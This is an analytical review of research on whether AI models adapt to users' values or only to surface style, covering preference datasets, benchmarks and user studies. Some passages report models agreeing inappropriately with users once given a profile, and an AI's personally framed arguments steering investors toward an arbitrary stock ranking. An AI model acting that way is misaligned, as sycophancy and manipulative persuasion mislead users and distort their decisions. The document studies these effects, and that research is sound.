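Larger models did slightly worse overall, but the pattern is uneven, so the results are better evidence that size doesn't help than that it hurts. In three of five comparisons between models from the same family, the smaller model followed the user's value more often, by a wide margin for Llama and a narrow one for GPT-4o. In the Gemini family, the larger model did better.

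Models also followed some values more often than others. They followed tradition in 51% of cases, universalism in 42%, and fidelity and self-improvement least often. Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each value's distinctiveness and popularity from 1 to 10. The odds of following a value rose by about 25% for each extra point of distinctiveness and fell by about 14% for each extra point of popularity. These are only correlations, but they suggest that models follow values that stand out in the text. For example, respect for traditional culture and religion is easy to spot in the description of an AI agent, while honesty is harder to notice because most agents are supposed to be honest.

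Pairs of models gave the same answer 74% of the time. Two models that each followed the value in a random 30% of cases would agree only 58% of the time, so something about particular questions pushed different models toward the same answer. The wording of the options is a likely cause.

### A default or a failure

The user's past choices don't show which explanation is right, just as picking a short answer based on duty over a long one based on autonomy doesn't show whether a user cares about brevity or duty. The results fit this well, since models followed the value in 31% of cases after a handful of examples and in 30% after both 20 and 40. If they had been learning to follow either the style or the value from the examples, ten times as many should have made some difference.

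The 30% is therefore best understood as a measure of what models assume before they have any evidence. It is a poor measure of how strongly they assume it, because a predictor that estimated the shallow feature was the real reason in 55% of cases would do best to pick the shallow option every time, and would score zero. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the choice that fits the value is not always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates.

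A second problem is that people may not be evenly split on the shallow features. Thirteen raters judged how people would divide between the two options in each candidate pair. They expected an even split in only 22% of ratings, and in 39% they expected many more people to prefer one option. The team then favoured the more neutral pairs, which reduces the problem. However, its published procedure uses each pair of values in both orders but appears to use each pair of shallow features in only one. If so, the simulated users always want frequent updates and never minimal ones. A model that picks frequent updates only as a guess at what most people like would then seem to have learned a shallow preference from the user.

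The result with explicit instructions is much better evidence of a failure than the 30% rate without them, because the instructions removed the ambiguity about the goal. The prompt told the models to choose based on the user's underlying values, not shallow preferences, and to defer to the values if the two conflicted. A model that could separate the two should have scored well above 50%. Six of the nine models improved significantly, but the overall rate rose only to 33%, and the best model reached 44%.

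The models probably fail to identify the user's value. When the team named the value a user preferred and asked which of two options the user would choose, language models were right 95% of the time. The task was also easier because the prompt gave no sign that the user cared about a shallow feature as well. Still, the result shows that models can apply a value once they know what it is.

The options may also make identification harder than it should be. In the legal trial, one chosen option describes keeping the user informed as a form of transparency that may help prevent problems. A model told to look for underlying values could reasonably conclude that this user values transparency, which would make Option B, with its frequent updates, the better answer. Option B also deals with potential errors, which is close to preventing harm. People may have classed frequent feedback as shallow in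 the abstract, but a lawyer who wants to know what is happening to a client's case might call it a matter of responsibility.

Step-by-step reasoning had opposite effects in the two experiments. In Ghate and colleagues' experiment, it raised GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy by five or six points when the prompt contained the user's values. In the Deep Value Benchmark, it lowered the average rate at which models chose by value rather than by shallow feature from 30% to 25%, and Ashkinaze and colleagues report that the rationales often mentioned the shallow features. Reasoning seems to help a model apply a stated value, but when no value is stated, the model bases its reasons on whatever is easiest to see in the examples, usually the shallow feature.

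Defaulting to the shallow explanation could matter for a personal assistant even if it isn't a mistake in the benchmark. Suppose the daughter has accepted several short answers that put family duty first. If the assistant concludes that she likes short answers, it may later give her one that recommends a care home. It has no evidence against that conclusion, but it could offer both views or ask her what matters most. The Deep Value Benchmark allows only "Option A" or "Option B", so it can't distinguish a model that is sure of the shallow explanation from one that would have asked.

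### Newer models

Neither experiment seems to have a published rerun on models from 2026, and the models in both were modest even for 2025. Ghate and colleagues used small or fast models and turned off Gemini's thinking mode. Ashkinaze and colleagues included the full GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o but no model trained to reason at length, and they limited the models' rationales to about 50 words.

Much of the difficulty in Ghate and colleagues' experiment is finding one relevant statement among 200, and current models are far better at using long documents. With a full profile, their accuracy would probably be well above 75%, especially if they were told to put values first. It is harder to predict whether they would still lean towards style without that instruction, because this depends partly on priorities and on how faint the contrast in values is.

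There is less reason to expect the 30% in the Deep Value Benchmark to rise. The examples would still give more capable models no evidence for favouring the value over the style, and among the 2025 models, larger ones did not reliably score higher. If a current model still scored near 33% in the condition with explicit instructions, while people given the same instructions and examples scored far higher, that would be strong evidence that models miss the values behind people's choices.

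## What people's recorded preferences are about

Real people, unlike the invented users of most benchmarks, can disagree about anything, but their feedback doesn't always reveal their values. A recorded choice shows only which answer someone preferred. It is evidence of that person's values only if the answers expressed different values and the person chose between them for that reason. Often, at least one of these conditions isn't met.

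### How PRISM works

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Two subgroups roughly match the UK and US populations in age, ethnicity and gender. The full sample leans towards white, Western and educated people, and nearly all the conversations are in English.

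In the survey, participants described their own values in a few sentences, wrote instructions for how an AI should behave, and used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important various qualities are in a language model. Most agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings between 86 and 89. They were much more divided on whether it should reflect their own values, and many did not particularly want it to. The average rating for that quality was 54, with a standard deviation of 26. The ratings nearly followed a normal curve, so about two-thirds of participants fell between 28 and 80.

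Of the 1,500, 1,396 went on to talk to language models. Kirk and colleagues asked each of them for six conversations, two of each type:

| Type | What to talk about | Conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unguided | "anything" | 3,113 |
| Values guided | "something important to you or that represents your values" | 2,460 |
| Controversy guided | Something on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree | 2,438 |

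The instructions changed what people talked about, as intended. Abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict came up more in the controversy-guided conversations, while relationships, job searches and religion came up more in the values-guided ones. Unguided conversations were more often about recipes, travel and popular culture.

After the participant's opening message, up to four of 21 models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The model with the highest rating continued the conversation. After that, the participant compared two replies from that one model, which were more alike in style and content than the first replies. The models had instructions to keep their replies to about 50 words. This limit partly controls for length, one of the most troublesome style attributes, but leaves little room for the reasons behind advice.

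At the end of each conversation, participants used another set of sliders to explain why they had preferred their top-rated first reply. They also wrote a comment, 29 words long on average. The reasons they gave were only weakly related to what they had called important in the survey.

Participants chose their own topics, so few of them judged answers to the same question. But Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of messages asking whether God exists, from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. Across such clusters, people's preferences still differed when the question was effectively the same, so topic isn't the only cause of disagreement. This doesn't show that belief was the cause.

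### The reasons people gave

In 2026, Yao and colleagues, who built Re3Culture, used PRISM to check whether people's choices reflect their values. They selected 200 participants who had at least three values-guided or controversy-guided conversations. GPT-5.4 labelled the reasons given in the comments from 775 of these conversations, with more than one label allowed. The table shows the results beside the average slider ratings that Kirk and colleagues had collected across all three types of conversation.

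| Reason | Share of comments that mention it | Average importance on the slider (1–100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 55.7% | 82.5 |
| Factuality | 29.5% | 79.3 |
| Fluency | 17.4% | 82.5 |
| Several viewpoints | 11.7% | 66.0 |
| Agreement with the person's values | 11.4% | 66.9 |

Only 11.4% of comments (about 88) mentioned agreement with the person's values, although all of these conversations were meant to be about values or controversy. Yao and colleagues conclude that a preference label does not reliably indicate value agreement.

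The conclusion is probably right, but 11.4% is a poor estimate of how often people chose an answer because of their values. Yao and colleagues treat the comments as explanations of people's preferences, but people were asked for feedback on the whole conversation, including what was good or bad, what was missing, and what an ideal interaction would look like. Someone who chose an answer because it agreed with her about abortion might well use the comment box to complain that the model repeated itself.

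On the sliders, participants did rate their reasons for choosing one answer over the others, and values scored 66.9, which is not negligible. But a slider may suggest a reason that the participant had not considered, and ratings of every reason tended to bunch towards the top of the scale. The sliders therefore probably overstate the role of values, while the comments probably understate it. In both, values came well behind helpfulness and factuality.

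People may also fail to mention values that influenced their preferences. Suppose the daughter with the ageing mother believes strongly in family duty and prefers the answer that tells her to take her mother in. She might call it helpful or realistic, because advice that fits her convictions looks like good advice to her. GPT-5.4 would label her comment "helpfulness", because it was instructed to record only stated reasons. Yao and colleagues conclude that the general quality of an answer shapes these preferences more than value agreement does. The labels alone can't support that conclusion because, according to the paper's appendix, they record the reasons people state, not the causes of their preferences.

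They also tested whether people mention values more when the answers differ more in values. GPT-5.4 listed up to five principles that each answer endorsed, and they measured the distance between the preferred and rejected answers. In the quarter of cases with the smallest distance, 5.7% of comments cited value agreement. The share was 15.5% in the next quarter, 13.9% in the third, and 10.4% in the quarter with the largest distance.

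If each quarter contains about 194 conversations, these percentages correspond to roughly 11, 30, 27 and 20 comments. The rise from 11 to 30 is unlikely to be chance, but the later drop from 30 to 20 could easily be. So people seem to mention values more once the answers differ in values at all. But they don't mention values even more as the differences grow, which counts against interpreting their choices as preferences about values.

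The distance measure may explain some of this. Yao and colleagues assigned the maximum distance to pairs in which one answer endorsed a principle and the other endorsed none. A model that declined to discuss abortion would often produce such a pair, and people who rejected its answer would be more likely to call it unhelpful than to say it conflicted with their values. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals lowered ratings in PRISM.

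Kirk and colleagues found that surface features explained only 6% of the variation in PRISM participants' ratings, so it would be a mistake to infer that participants were mostly choosing by style. The features included length, line breaks, numbered lists, refusals and phrases such as "As an AI". The remaining 94% covers everything from factual errors to moral disagreement to chance, and the data don't show how much each contributed.

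### When every answer has the same values

People can't choose an answer for its values if all the answers express the same values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) and built the Community Alignment dataset, first released in 2025, to address it.

The study began with a survey of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The survey used 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. For each request, the team prepared two answers from opposite ends of a value dimension and a balanced one in between, then added the ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each participant saw 20 requests in a local language and picked a favourite answer to each.

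About 70% of the requests used the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. On those, choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a traditional or survival answer 0, and a balanced answer 0.5. Each participant's averages on the two axes gave their position on the map. Then 21 language models answered the same requests freely, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell.

In all five countries, people clustered around the balanced point, with substantial numbers in every quarter of the map. When answering in English, almost all the models were in the secular, self-expression quarter. Ghate and colleagues found the same default when models judged answers without a user profile. Only 41% of participants matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both axes. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some moved towards traditional and survival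 values in Hindi.

The comparison exaggerates how varied people are. If the requests were split evenly between the axes, each person's position on an axis is based on about seven choices, or fewer if they sometimes picked the Llama answer, which the main analysis left out. Someone who chose at random among the three prepared answers would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so people would look varied even if their values had no effect on their choices. Each model's position is based on all the requests, so it varies less by chance. But chance doesn't explain why 21 models from different developers all ended up on the same side.

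This lean matters for preference data because researchers usually get the answers that people compare by having one model write several independently, with some randomness in the choice of words, or by taking one answer from each of several models. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, only 15% of sets of four independent answers contained at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% contained at least one that expressed survival values.

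The 15% figure is consistent with each of four answers having a 4% chance of being traditional, since 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. At that rate, a person would have to read 23 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. The actual number needed is probably higher, because some requests will almost never produce one. Increasing the randomness of the wording did not reliably help.

One user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might want an answer that draws on their faith, while another might want to hear that healing takes time. If all four answers are secular, the religious user still has to pick one and may pick the warmest, which the dataset then records as a preference for warmth. In the earlier formula for reward, Δ*v* is close to zero for every pair of these answers, so the choice provides almost no information about *w<sub>v</sub>*, the weight the user gives to values.

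### Making the answers differ

Zhang and colleagues propose "negatively-correlated sampling", which means producing a set of answers so that including one kind makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this using only a prompt, which asks one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes the answers one after another in a single reply, so each can differ from those before it. When the model writes them separately, it tends to repeat its default answer.

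The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, even though the prompt doesn't mention religion, tradition or security. The models could evidently already write such answers but seldom did by default.

The team tested whether this affects what a model can learn. They took the opening messages from PRISM and compared three sets of answers: PRISM's original answers from 21 models, independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, and answers from the same Llama model with the new prompt. GPT-4o labelled the preferred answer in each pair according to a single target value, such as tradition. The team then tried to steer two Llama models towards that value, either by putting ten labelled examples in the prompt or by training on the labels with one of three standard methods.

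When trained on the original PRISM answers, which came from 21 models, or on the independent Llama answers, models expressed the target value more strongly than the untrained model only about half the time, roughly what chance would give. When trained on the more varied answers, which came from one model with the new prompt, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time.

This is a more serious problem for PRISM than the reasons in the comments. Models learned little about values from PRISM's answers even when GPT-4o chose by values alone, so the problem would remain if every participant had ignored style, helpfulness and accuracy. GPT-4o's labels matched the team's own 86% of the time on the secular–traditional axis and 78% on the other. But it labelled all three sets, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the gap between them.

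The experiment applies more narrowly to personalization, because each trained model learned one value and applied it to everyone. An assistant that serves many people would also have to work out which of them hold that value, usually from far fewer choices.

### The Community Alignment data

Zhang and colleagues used the new method to collect choices from annotators in the same five countries. For the opening message of each conversation, an annotator saw three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary Llama answer. Some opening messages came from the team, so that many people would judge the same answers, and the annotators wrote the others. The resulting dataset is much larger than PRISM:

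| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts given to at least ten people | None by design | 2,582 |
| Written feedback | On the whole conversation | On the choice itself, for 44% of comparisons |

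The number of comparisons per person may matter most for personalization. PRISM's median of 19 is well below the roughly 40 sharply contrasting pairs needed in the earlier example of the two sisters. A median of 67 comparisons is more promising, although only some of them will involve the values that matter to a particular person.

When ten people judge the same four answers to a shared prompt, researchers can also separate disagreement between people from differences between questions, which is hard to do with PRISM.

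However, better answers fix only one of the two problems. Annotators can still choose for reasons unrelated to values, and the instruction to represent diverse values does not keep tone or detail constant. One annotator explained preferring an answer for its "measured advice" and for recognizing that children develop at their own pace. "Measured" could refer to tone, while the remark about children is closer to a view about how to raise them. The choice alone would not distinguish these reasons. But each explanation belongs to a single choice, so repeating the analysis by Yao and colleagues on this dataset would avoid the main weakness of their work on PRISM.

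### Disagreement between raters

Researchers can also have several people rate the same answer and study where the raters disagree. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, 2025). The prompts all concerned gender, and the answers came from a small model without safety filtering, so that some would be objectionable. Each person rated five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Each of the 1,761 answers had about three raters.

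Ali and colleagues report that raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, but they counted any difference on the five-point scale as disagreement, including one between "agree" and "strongly agree". Suppose three raters share exactly the same opinion of an answer, and each independently gives the score that matches it half the time, a score one point too high a quarter of the time, and a score one point too low a quarter of the time. All three give the same score with probability 0.5³ + 2 × 0.25³ = 0.16, so they would be counted as disagreeing 84% of the time. The 85.3% figure is therefore compatible with almost any amount of real disagreement.

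The differences between groups are better evidence. Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. People also varied a great deal within each group. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

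To test whether these differences carry over into models, the team trained seven models separately on each group's ratings, using equal amounts of data, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049, or about five percentage points, higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on white instead of Black participants' ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.046. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

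These effects are statistically reliable but small compared with the effect of training on toxicity ratings at all. Training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between using women's and men's ratings.

The effects also did not spread from one quality to the other. Training on women's toxicity ratings did not noticeably change emotional awareness, and training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness did not change toxicity. These results don't tell us whether the models learned isolated habits or would generalize to a group's wider values, because women and men had not differed significantly in how they rated emotional awareness, and liberals and conservatives had not differed significantly on toxicity. Emotional awareness also resembles warmth, a style attribute, more than a principle.

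Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, taking the majority vote reduced it by 0.158, and using only unanimous items reduced it by 0.039. Keeping every rating gives the model more examples, which could explain part of its advantage. But averaging the ratings, which leaves only one label per answer, still reduced toxicity by 0.229. Majority voting apparently discards useful information about how strongly people feel, whatever their reasons.

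### Asking people for their values

A researcher can ask people about their values instead of inferring them from choices or ratings. Yao and colleagues did this for Re3Culture with more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each participant first completed a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. They then picked questions they considered realistic, important in their culture, and likely to divide it from other cultures. For each question, they selected the relevant values from a list, ranked them, and wrote an answer that followed the ranking. They did this once from their own point of view and once from what they took to be their community's.

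With both kinds of data from the same people, the team tested how well a value profile predicts someone's priorities in a particular situation. GPT-5.4 matched each value a participant had selected to one of Schwartz's ten. The team then checked how often the questionnaire predicted which of the selected values the participant would put first. It was right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Questionnaires from people with very different profiles did worse, so a person's own profile does carry some information.

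The test is hard because it compares only values that the participant already thought relevant, so it doesn't measure how well the questionnaire predicts which values a person would select. Each score also rests on only two or three answers, since the questionnaire has 21 questions for ten values. Profiles may therefore be more useful than 53% suggests. Still, the result suggests that value pairs built from a user's survey scores may not match the user's priorities in a particular situation. A daughter who generally ranks tradition above self-direction may not do so when deciding whether to give up her job.

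Participants' average priorities changed with the topic. On law, rights and social justice, they gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.201 to 0.153). On personal life choices, they gave self-direction much more weight than conformity (0.361 to 0.115). Because these figures average over people and questions, and the list of values varied between questions, they don't show that individuals reversed their own rankings. But they mean that an assistant with a single fixed ranking for each user would often apply the wrong one.

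The written answers also include examples of people who reach the same conclusion from different values. In one question, participants had to say whether neighbours should put pressure on residents who don't comply with requests to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. Two people from Singapore gave almost the same answer, that it should be a personal choice. One ranked educating people with facts first and using resources responsibly second, while the other ranked people's freedom to choose their own lives first. They would probably disagree about a public campaign to save electricity, but that couldn't be predicted from their answers about air conditioning.

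Re3Culture also tested simulated users by having language models play members of each culture. Even with details such as age and region, the simulated people varied less than the real ones. They also tended to match what participants thought their community believed better than what participants believed themselves. This adds to the earlier doubt about PERSONA's simulated choices. The simulations miss considerable variety, since differences between demographic groups within a culture averaged 0.306 on the paper's measure, not far below the 0.354 between cultures.

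Ranked values and a written answer are more informative than a choice between two answers, because they record what the person would have said and why. They also take each participant much more work. To test whether the rankings were meaningful, Yao and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer was consistent with its author's ranked values. The model judged 95.3% of the answers consistent. When the researchers swapped the top two values, it judged 84.5% of the same answers consistent.

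The rate is high partly because participants were told to write answers that followed their rankings. The modest drop is more informative. The judge could tell from the answer that the values were in the right order in only 34.9% of cases. In most of the others, the answer fitted the values but didn't show which came first, so even someone who had read the full answer would have had to ask about the order.

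## Personalized assistants in use, and whether they should adapt to values

Personalizing an answer can change both what people decide and how much they like the answer, but the two effects don't always go together. An experiment on investment advice is the clearest example.

### The same advice, framed for the listener

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 US investors to rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI model (GPT-5.4), and rank them again. The stocks were those of real pharmaceutical companies, with the names removed. Each came with arguments for and against buying, so no ranking was obviously right. The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the team assigned in rotation, regardless of the participant's own.

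For half the participants, the AI matched its manner to their personality, so an extravert got exclamation marks and emoji. Independently, half the participants got arguments fitted to their lives. For these, the AI had their age, job, income, household and scores on a short version of Schwartz's value survey, and every reply had to connect a point about a stock to a fact about them. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the argument stayed the same. Matching personality is a matter of style, while arguments fitted to different people's values form value pairs.

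The table shows how many participants changed their ranking, and how far they moved towards the AI's ranking on a scale where 4 is the maximum.

| | Changed ranking, without | Changed ranking, with | Movement, without | Movement, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Style matching | 40.8% | 53.3% | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Personal framing | 35.0% | 59.2% | 0.98 | 1.48 |

Personal framing had a clear effect on both measures. Style matching did not move people towards the AI's ranking at all, and its effect on whether they changed their minds was not significant after the team corrected for the number of tests. This does not show that style has no effect, because the 95% interval for the 12.5-point difference runs from about 0 to 25 points and the style treatment was milder than the framing. On a seven-point scale, style matching raised participants' ratings of how well the AI's way of communicating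 suited them from 4.72 to 5.23, whereas framing raised their ratings of how tailored the advice was to them from 3.39 to 5.57.

The experiment can't show that appealing to values persuaded participants, because the framing combined values with income, age and other characteristics. The framing also didn't affect every outcome. Participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each stock shifted towards the AI's view by about 27 points with or without it.

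Personal framing made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, even though the ranking was arbitrary and had nothing to do with their interests. Most worryingly, although participants reported feeling more influenced (5.20 against 4.46 out of 7), Rahman and colleagues found no reliable change in how correct, trustworthy or likeable they thought the AI was. A benchmark that scores only satisfaction would have missed the effect.

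### Which users gain from a profile

Personalization can also make answers worse. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 requests from the logs of a large Chinese AI assistant, all from sessions in which the user gave negative feedback. Each request comes with a profile of the user's feedback habits, age, device, AI use, stage of life, region and schooling. The profile doesn't cover religion, politics or morals, and the researchers screened out politically sensitive conversations.

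Seven assistants answered each request with and without the user's profile. A reward model that also saw the profile then predicted which answer the user would prefer, and it chose the personalized one only 45.2% of the time. The users did not judge these answers themselves, but on a separate set of choices made by real users, the reward model was right 82% of the time, about as often as human annotators.

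Results varied widely around the average. The reward model rated personalized answers higher in 63% of comparisons for users who give a lot of feedback and 61% for users who are mostly critical, but in fewer than 40% for the two groups that give little or none. Those two groups made up about two-thirds of the cases. A company that tuned personalization to users who give feedback might therefore make the product worse for most of the others.

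Length seems to explain part of the failure. The more an assistant shortened its answers when it had a profile, the worse its personalized answers did with the reward model (*r* = 0.96). GPT-5.5 was the only assistant that did not systematically shorten its answers, and the only one whose personalized answers won in every group. But the correlation is based on only seven assistants, and reward models often score long answers higher. Verbosity was also one of the three most common faults in the original conversations, so real users would probably not dislike most of the cuts.

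Hong and colleagues also tested how profiles affect judges' predictions. On pairs where the better answer was the one suited to the user's style, profiles raised the accuracy of 19 judges by an average of 10.7 percentage points. On pairs that depended on the user's current state, underlying need or long-term preferences, the average change was less than two points. This fits what the profiles contain, since age and schooling give some idea of how much explanation a person wants but are poor evidence of what that person believes.

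### Learning about real users

Benchmarks with invented users usually give the model a clean description of each one. An assistant in use has to build that description from past conversations. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found that this is harder when the conversations are real. They had a language model extract lasting facts about users from WildChat conversations and from three synthetic datasets, including PrefEval. Human annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts from real conversations.

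More than half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralizations. For example, the model might conclude from one translation request that a user "is learning French". In another 16%, it mistook details of the task for facts about the user, such as five years of marketing experience mentioned in a fictional cover letter. Values seem at least as easy to get wrong in this way. An assistant might remember a user as a Christian because they once asked for help with a reading at a church funeral.

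Models also used too many of the facts they had extracted. Annotators who saw a new request and a list of facts about a user considered about 20% of the facts relevant, whereas five language models marked 40% to 60% as relevant. Even when the models received only the facts that most annotators had approved, annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than generic ones. LLM judges gave higher ratings, and several open-weight judges rewarded answers simply for mentioning something about the user, which had almost no effect on people's ratings.

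The 54.6% is a rough figure. The annotators did not know the users, so they could have missed details that mattered to them, and their ratings agreed only modestly with one another. "No better" also includes ties. The finding about extraction errors is more reliable, since people can tell that a fictional cover letter is poor evidence without knowing the user.

An easy partial remedy is to flag unsupported facts and send them back for revision. Zhang and colleagues did this with a small model trained on the annotators' judgments. In a trial with 250 facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%.

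### Five days of relationship advice

Single conversations might not show how people respond once they get used to an assistant that knows them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI remembered earlier sessions, another's had a summary of a long survey the participant had completed, and a control group's had neither.

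In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the AI and to find it more competent and useful. Personalization had no detectable effect on these trends, or on whether people accepted impossible suggestions from the AI in a final test. But people rated both personalized versions as much more tailored to them than the control.

After the first session, both personalized groups were less willing to take the AI's advice than the control group, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The gap later narrowed, especially for the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when an AI seems to know them before they have built any rapport. Intrusiveness of this kind can't explain the whole drop, because the memory group's AI had nothing to remember on the first day. Unlike the control group's model, the models in both personalized groups had instructions on how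 to personalize, and these instructions themselves may have put people off.

Memory also seems to have led people to reveal more. Personal disclosures per conversation rose by about 0.25 a day in the memory group and 0.16 in the control group, although participants' own reports of disclosure showed no difference. An assistant that remembers may therefore collect sensitive information faster than its users realize.

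The daily topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships, and people with different values would want different advice on both. But the study did not measure whether the advice was good or suited anyone's values.

### What ChatGPT's settings reach

ChatGPT's menu controls are almost entirely about style. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes settings for brevity, tone, formatting and emoji that adjust the "vibe" without changing capabilities. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates the controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists to December 2025. Each of these four controls can be set to more, less or default, which allows 81 combinations, but none lets users express a value, such as whether they think children owe their parents care.

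Other features accept free text or build up a record of the user, so they can reach further:

| Feature | What it is for | Levels it can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base style and tone | Presets such as Friendly, Professional, Candid and Quirky | Style |
| Characteristics | Warmth, enthusiasm, formatting, emoji | Style |
| Custom instructions | Tone, level of detail, areas of focus, in the user's own words | Any level, if the user states it |
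| Saved memories | Information kept from earlier conversations | Any level, stated or inferred |
| Financial memories | Personal finances, since June 2026 | Mostly tastes and practical constraints |

OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) suggests using custom instructions to make the assistant reflect the user's working style. But users could also state values there, such as "I believe family comes first". Saved memories can also override menu settings. According to OpenAI, a saved preference for serious, professional answers may take priority over a cheerful personality. Google's Gemini has a similar feature called "personal context".

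As a result, users can set style deliberately, but their values mostly reach the assistant through what they happen to write or what it infers. A daughter who wants advice that fits her sense of duty has to think to say so. Even if she does so in the text box, it is still unclear whether the assistant should take her side on a disputed question or only mention her view.

### The case for stopping at style

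Some people think assistants should not adapt to users' values, partly because an assistant given information about a user's beliefs may simply agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim it should correct, qualify or resist. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages designed to get models to agree with particular synthetic users. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the matching user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. Adding a different user's profile had little effect.

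The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so a profile does not always make a model much more sycophantic. Because the messages were meant to provoke agreement, the figures measure how susceptible the models are, not how often they are sycophantic in ordinary use.

The same study found only weak support for the common explanation that models are sycophantic because people reward sycophancy when they compare answers. The share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. This gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. One large exception was when users made a moral or interpersonal claim that was wrong. In those cases the gap was 23.4 points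 in Chatbot Arena, against −2.3 in Community Alignment. A company that tried to learn individual users' values from votes like those in Chatbot Arena might therefore partly be measuring how much each user likes to be agreed with.

Instructions to LLM judges can add to the problem. The researchers trained a small Llama model with judges told to reward values such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. One rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views. After training, the models agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than models trained with judges told to reward the opposite qualities. A developer training for a value therefore has to check which answers the judge rewards for it.

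In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found a more mixed pattern when they separated emotional support from agreement. They gave nine models questions with and without a randomly chosen persona, which consisted of demographic details and personality traits. A judge model then compared the two answers, so 50% means no difference.

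| Setting | What the judge compared | Personalized answer had more of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts whose author a web forum had judged at fault | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
| | Hedging or deference | 68.3% |
| | Attribution of responsibility | 50.3% |
| Requests for personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| | Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% |
| Debates | Openness to the user's position | 70.4% |

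When given a persona, the models comforted people more but did not consistently change how they assigned blame. They were much more likely to question how the user had framed the problem when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position in debates. In the one model tested with demographic details alone, those details were enough to make it more open. Neutral text in place of a persona had no such effect.

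The result on blame is somewhat reassuring for people who want a kind assistant that still says when they are wrong. However, Kelley and Riedl caution that real users may mistake warmth and hedging for agreement, even if a careful reader would not. The personas also contained no moral or political convictions, so the models had little reason to change their moral judgments. A profile in which the author believed parents must always be obeyed would have been a harder test.

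The risk of stereotyping is another reason to adapt only to style. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, warn that an assistant with little information about a user may assume the user resembles other people. They cite a system that treated making one's daughter sleep in her own bed as a sign of valuing power and conformity, though a parent might do that because everyone is tired. Wrongly assuming that someone likes bullet points does little harm, but a wrong guess about their religion could shape years of advice without the user ever seeing the guess.

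Guessing a user's values correctly also has risks. An assistant that keeps answering from within a user's outlook may strengthen it, and Kirk and colleagues worry that millions of such assistants would divide people, as they fear social media feeds have. Writing in 2023, they argued largely by analogy with those feeds and with recommender systems, so this is a reason for concern rather than a finding. Records of users' values are also dangerous. A leaked list of someone's views on God, abortion and national loyalty would do more harm than a leaked preference for short paragraphs, and the list would be useful to anyone who wanted to influence that person. The investment experiment gives some support to the worry about influence, since personal framing helped an AI promote a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance.

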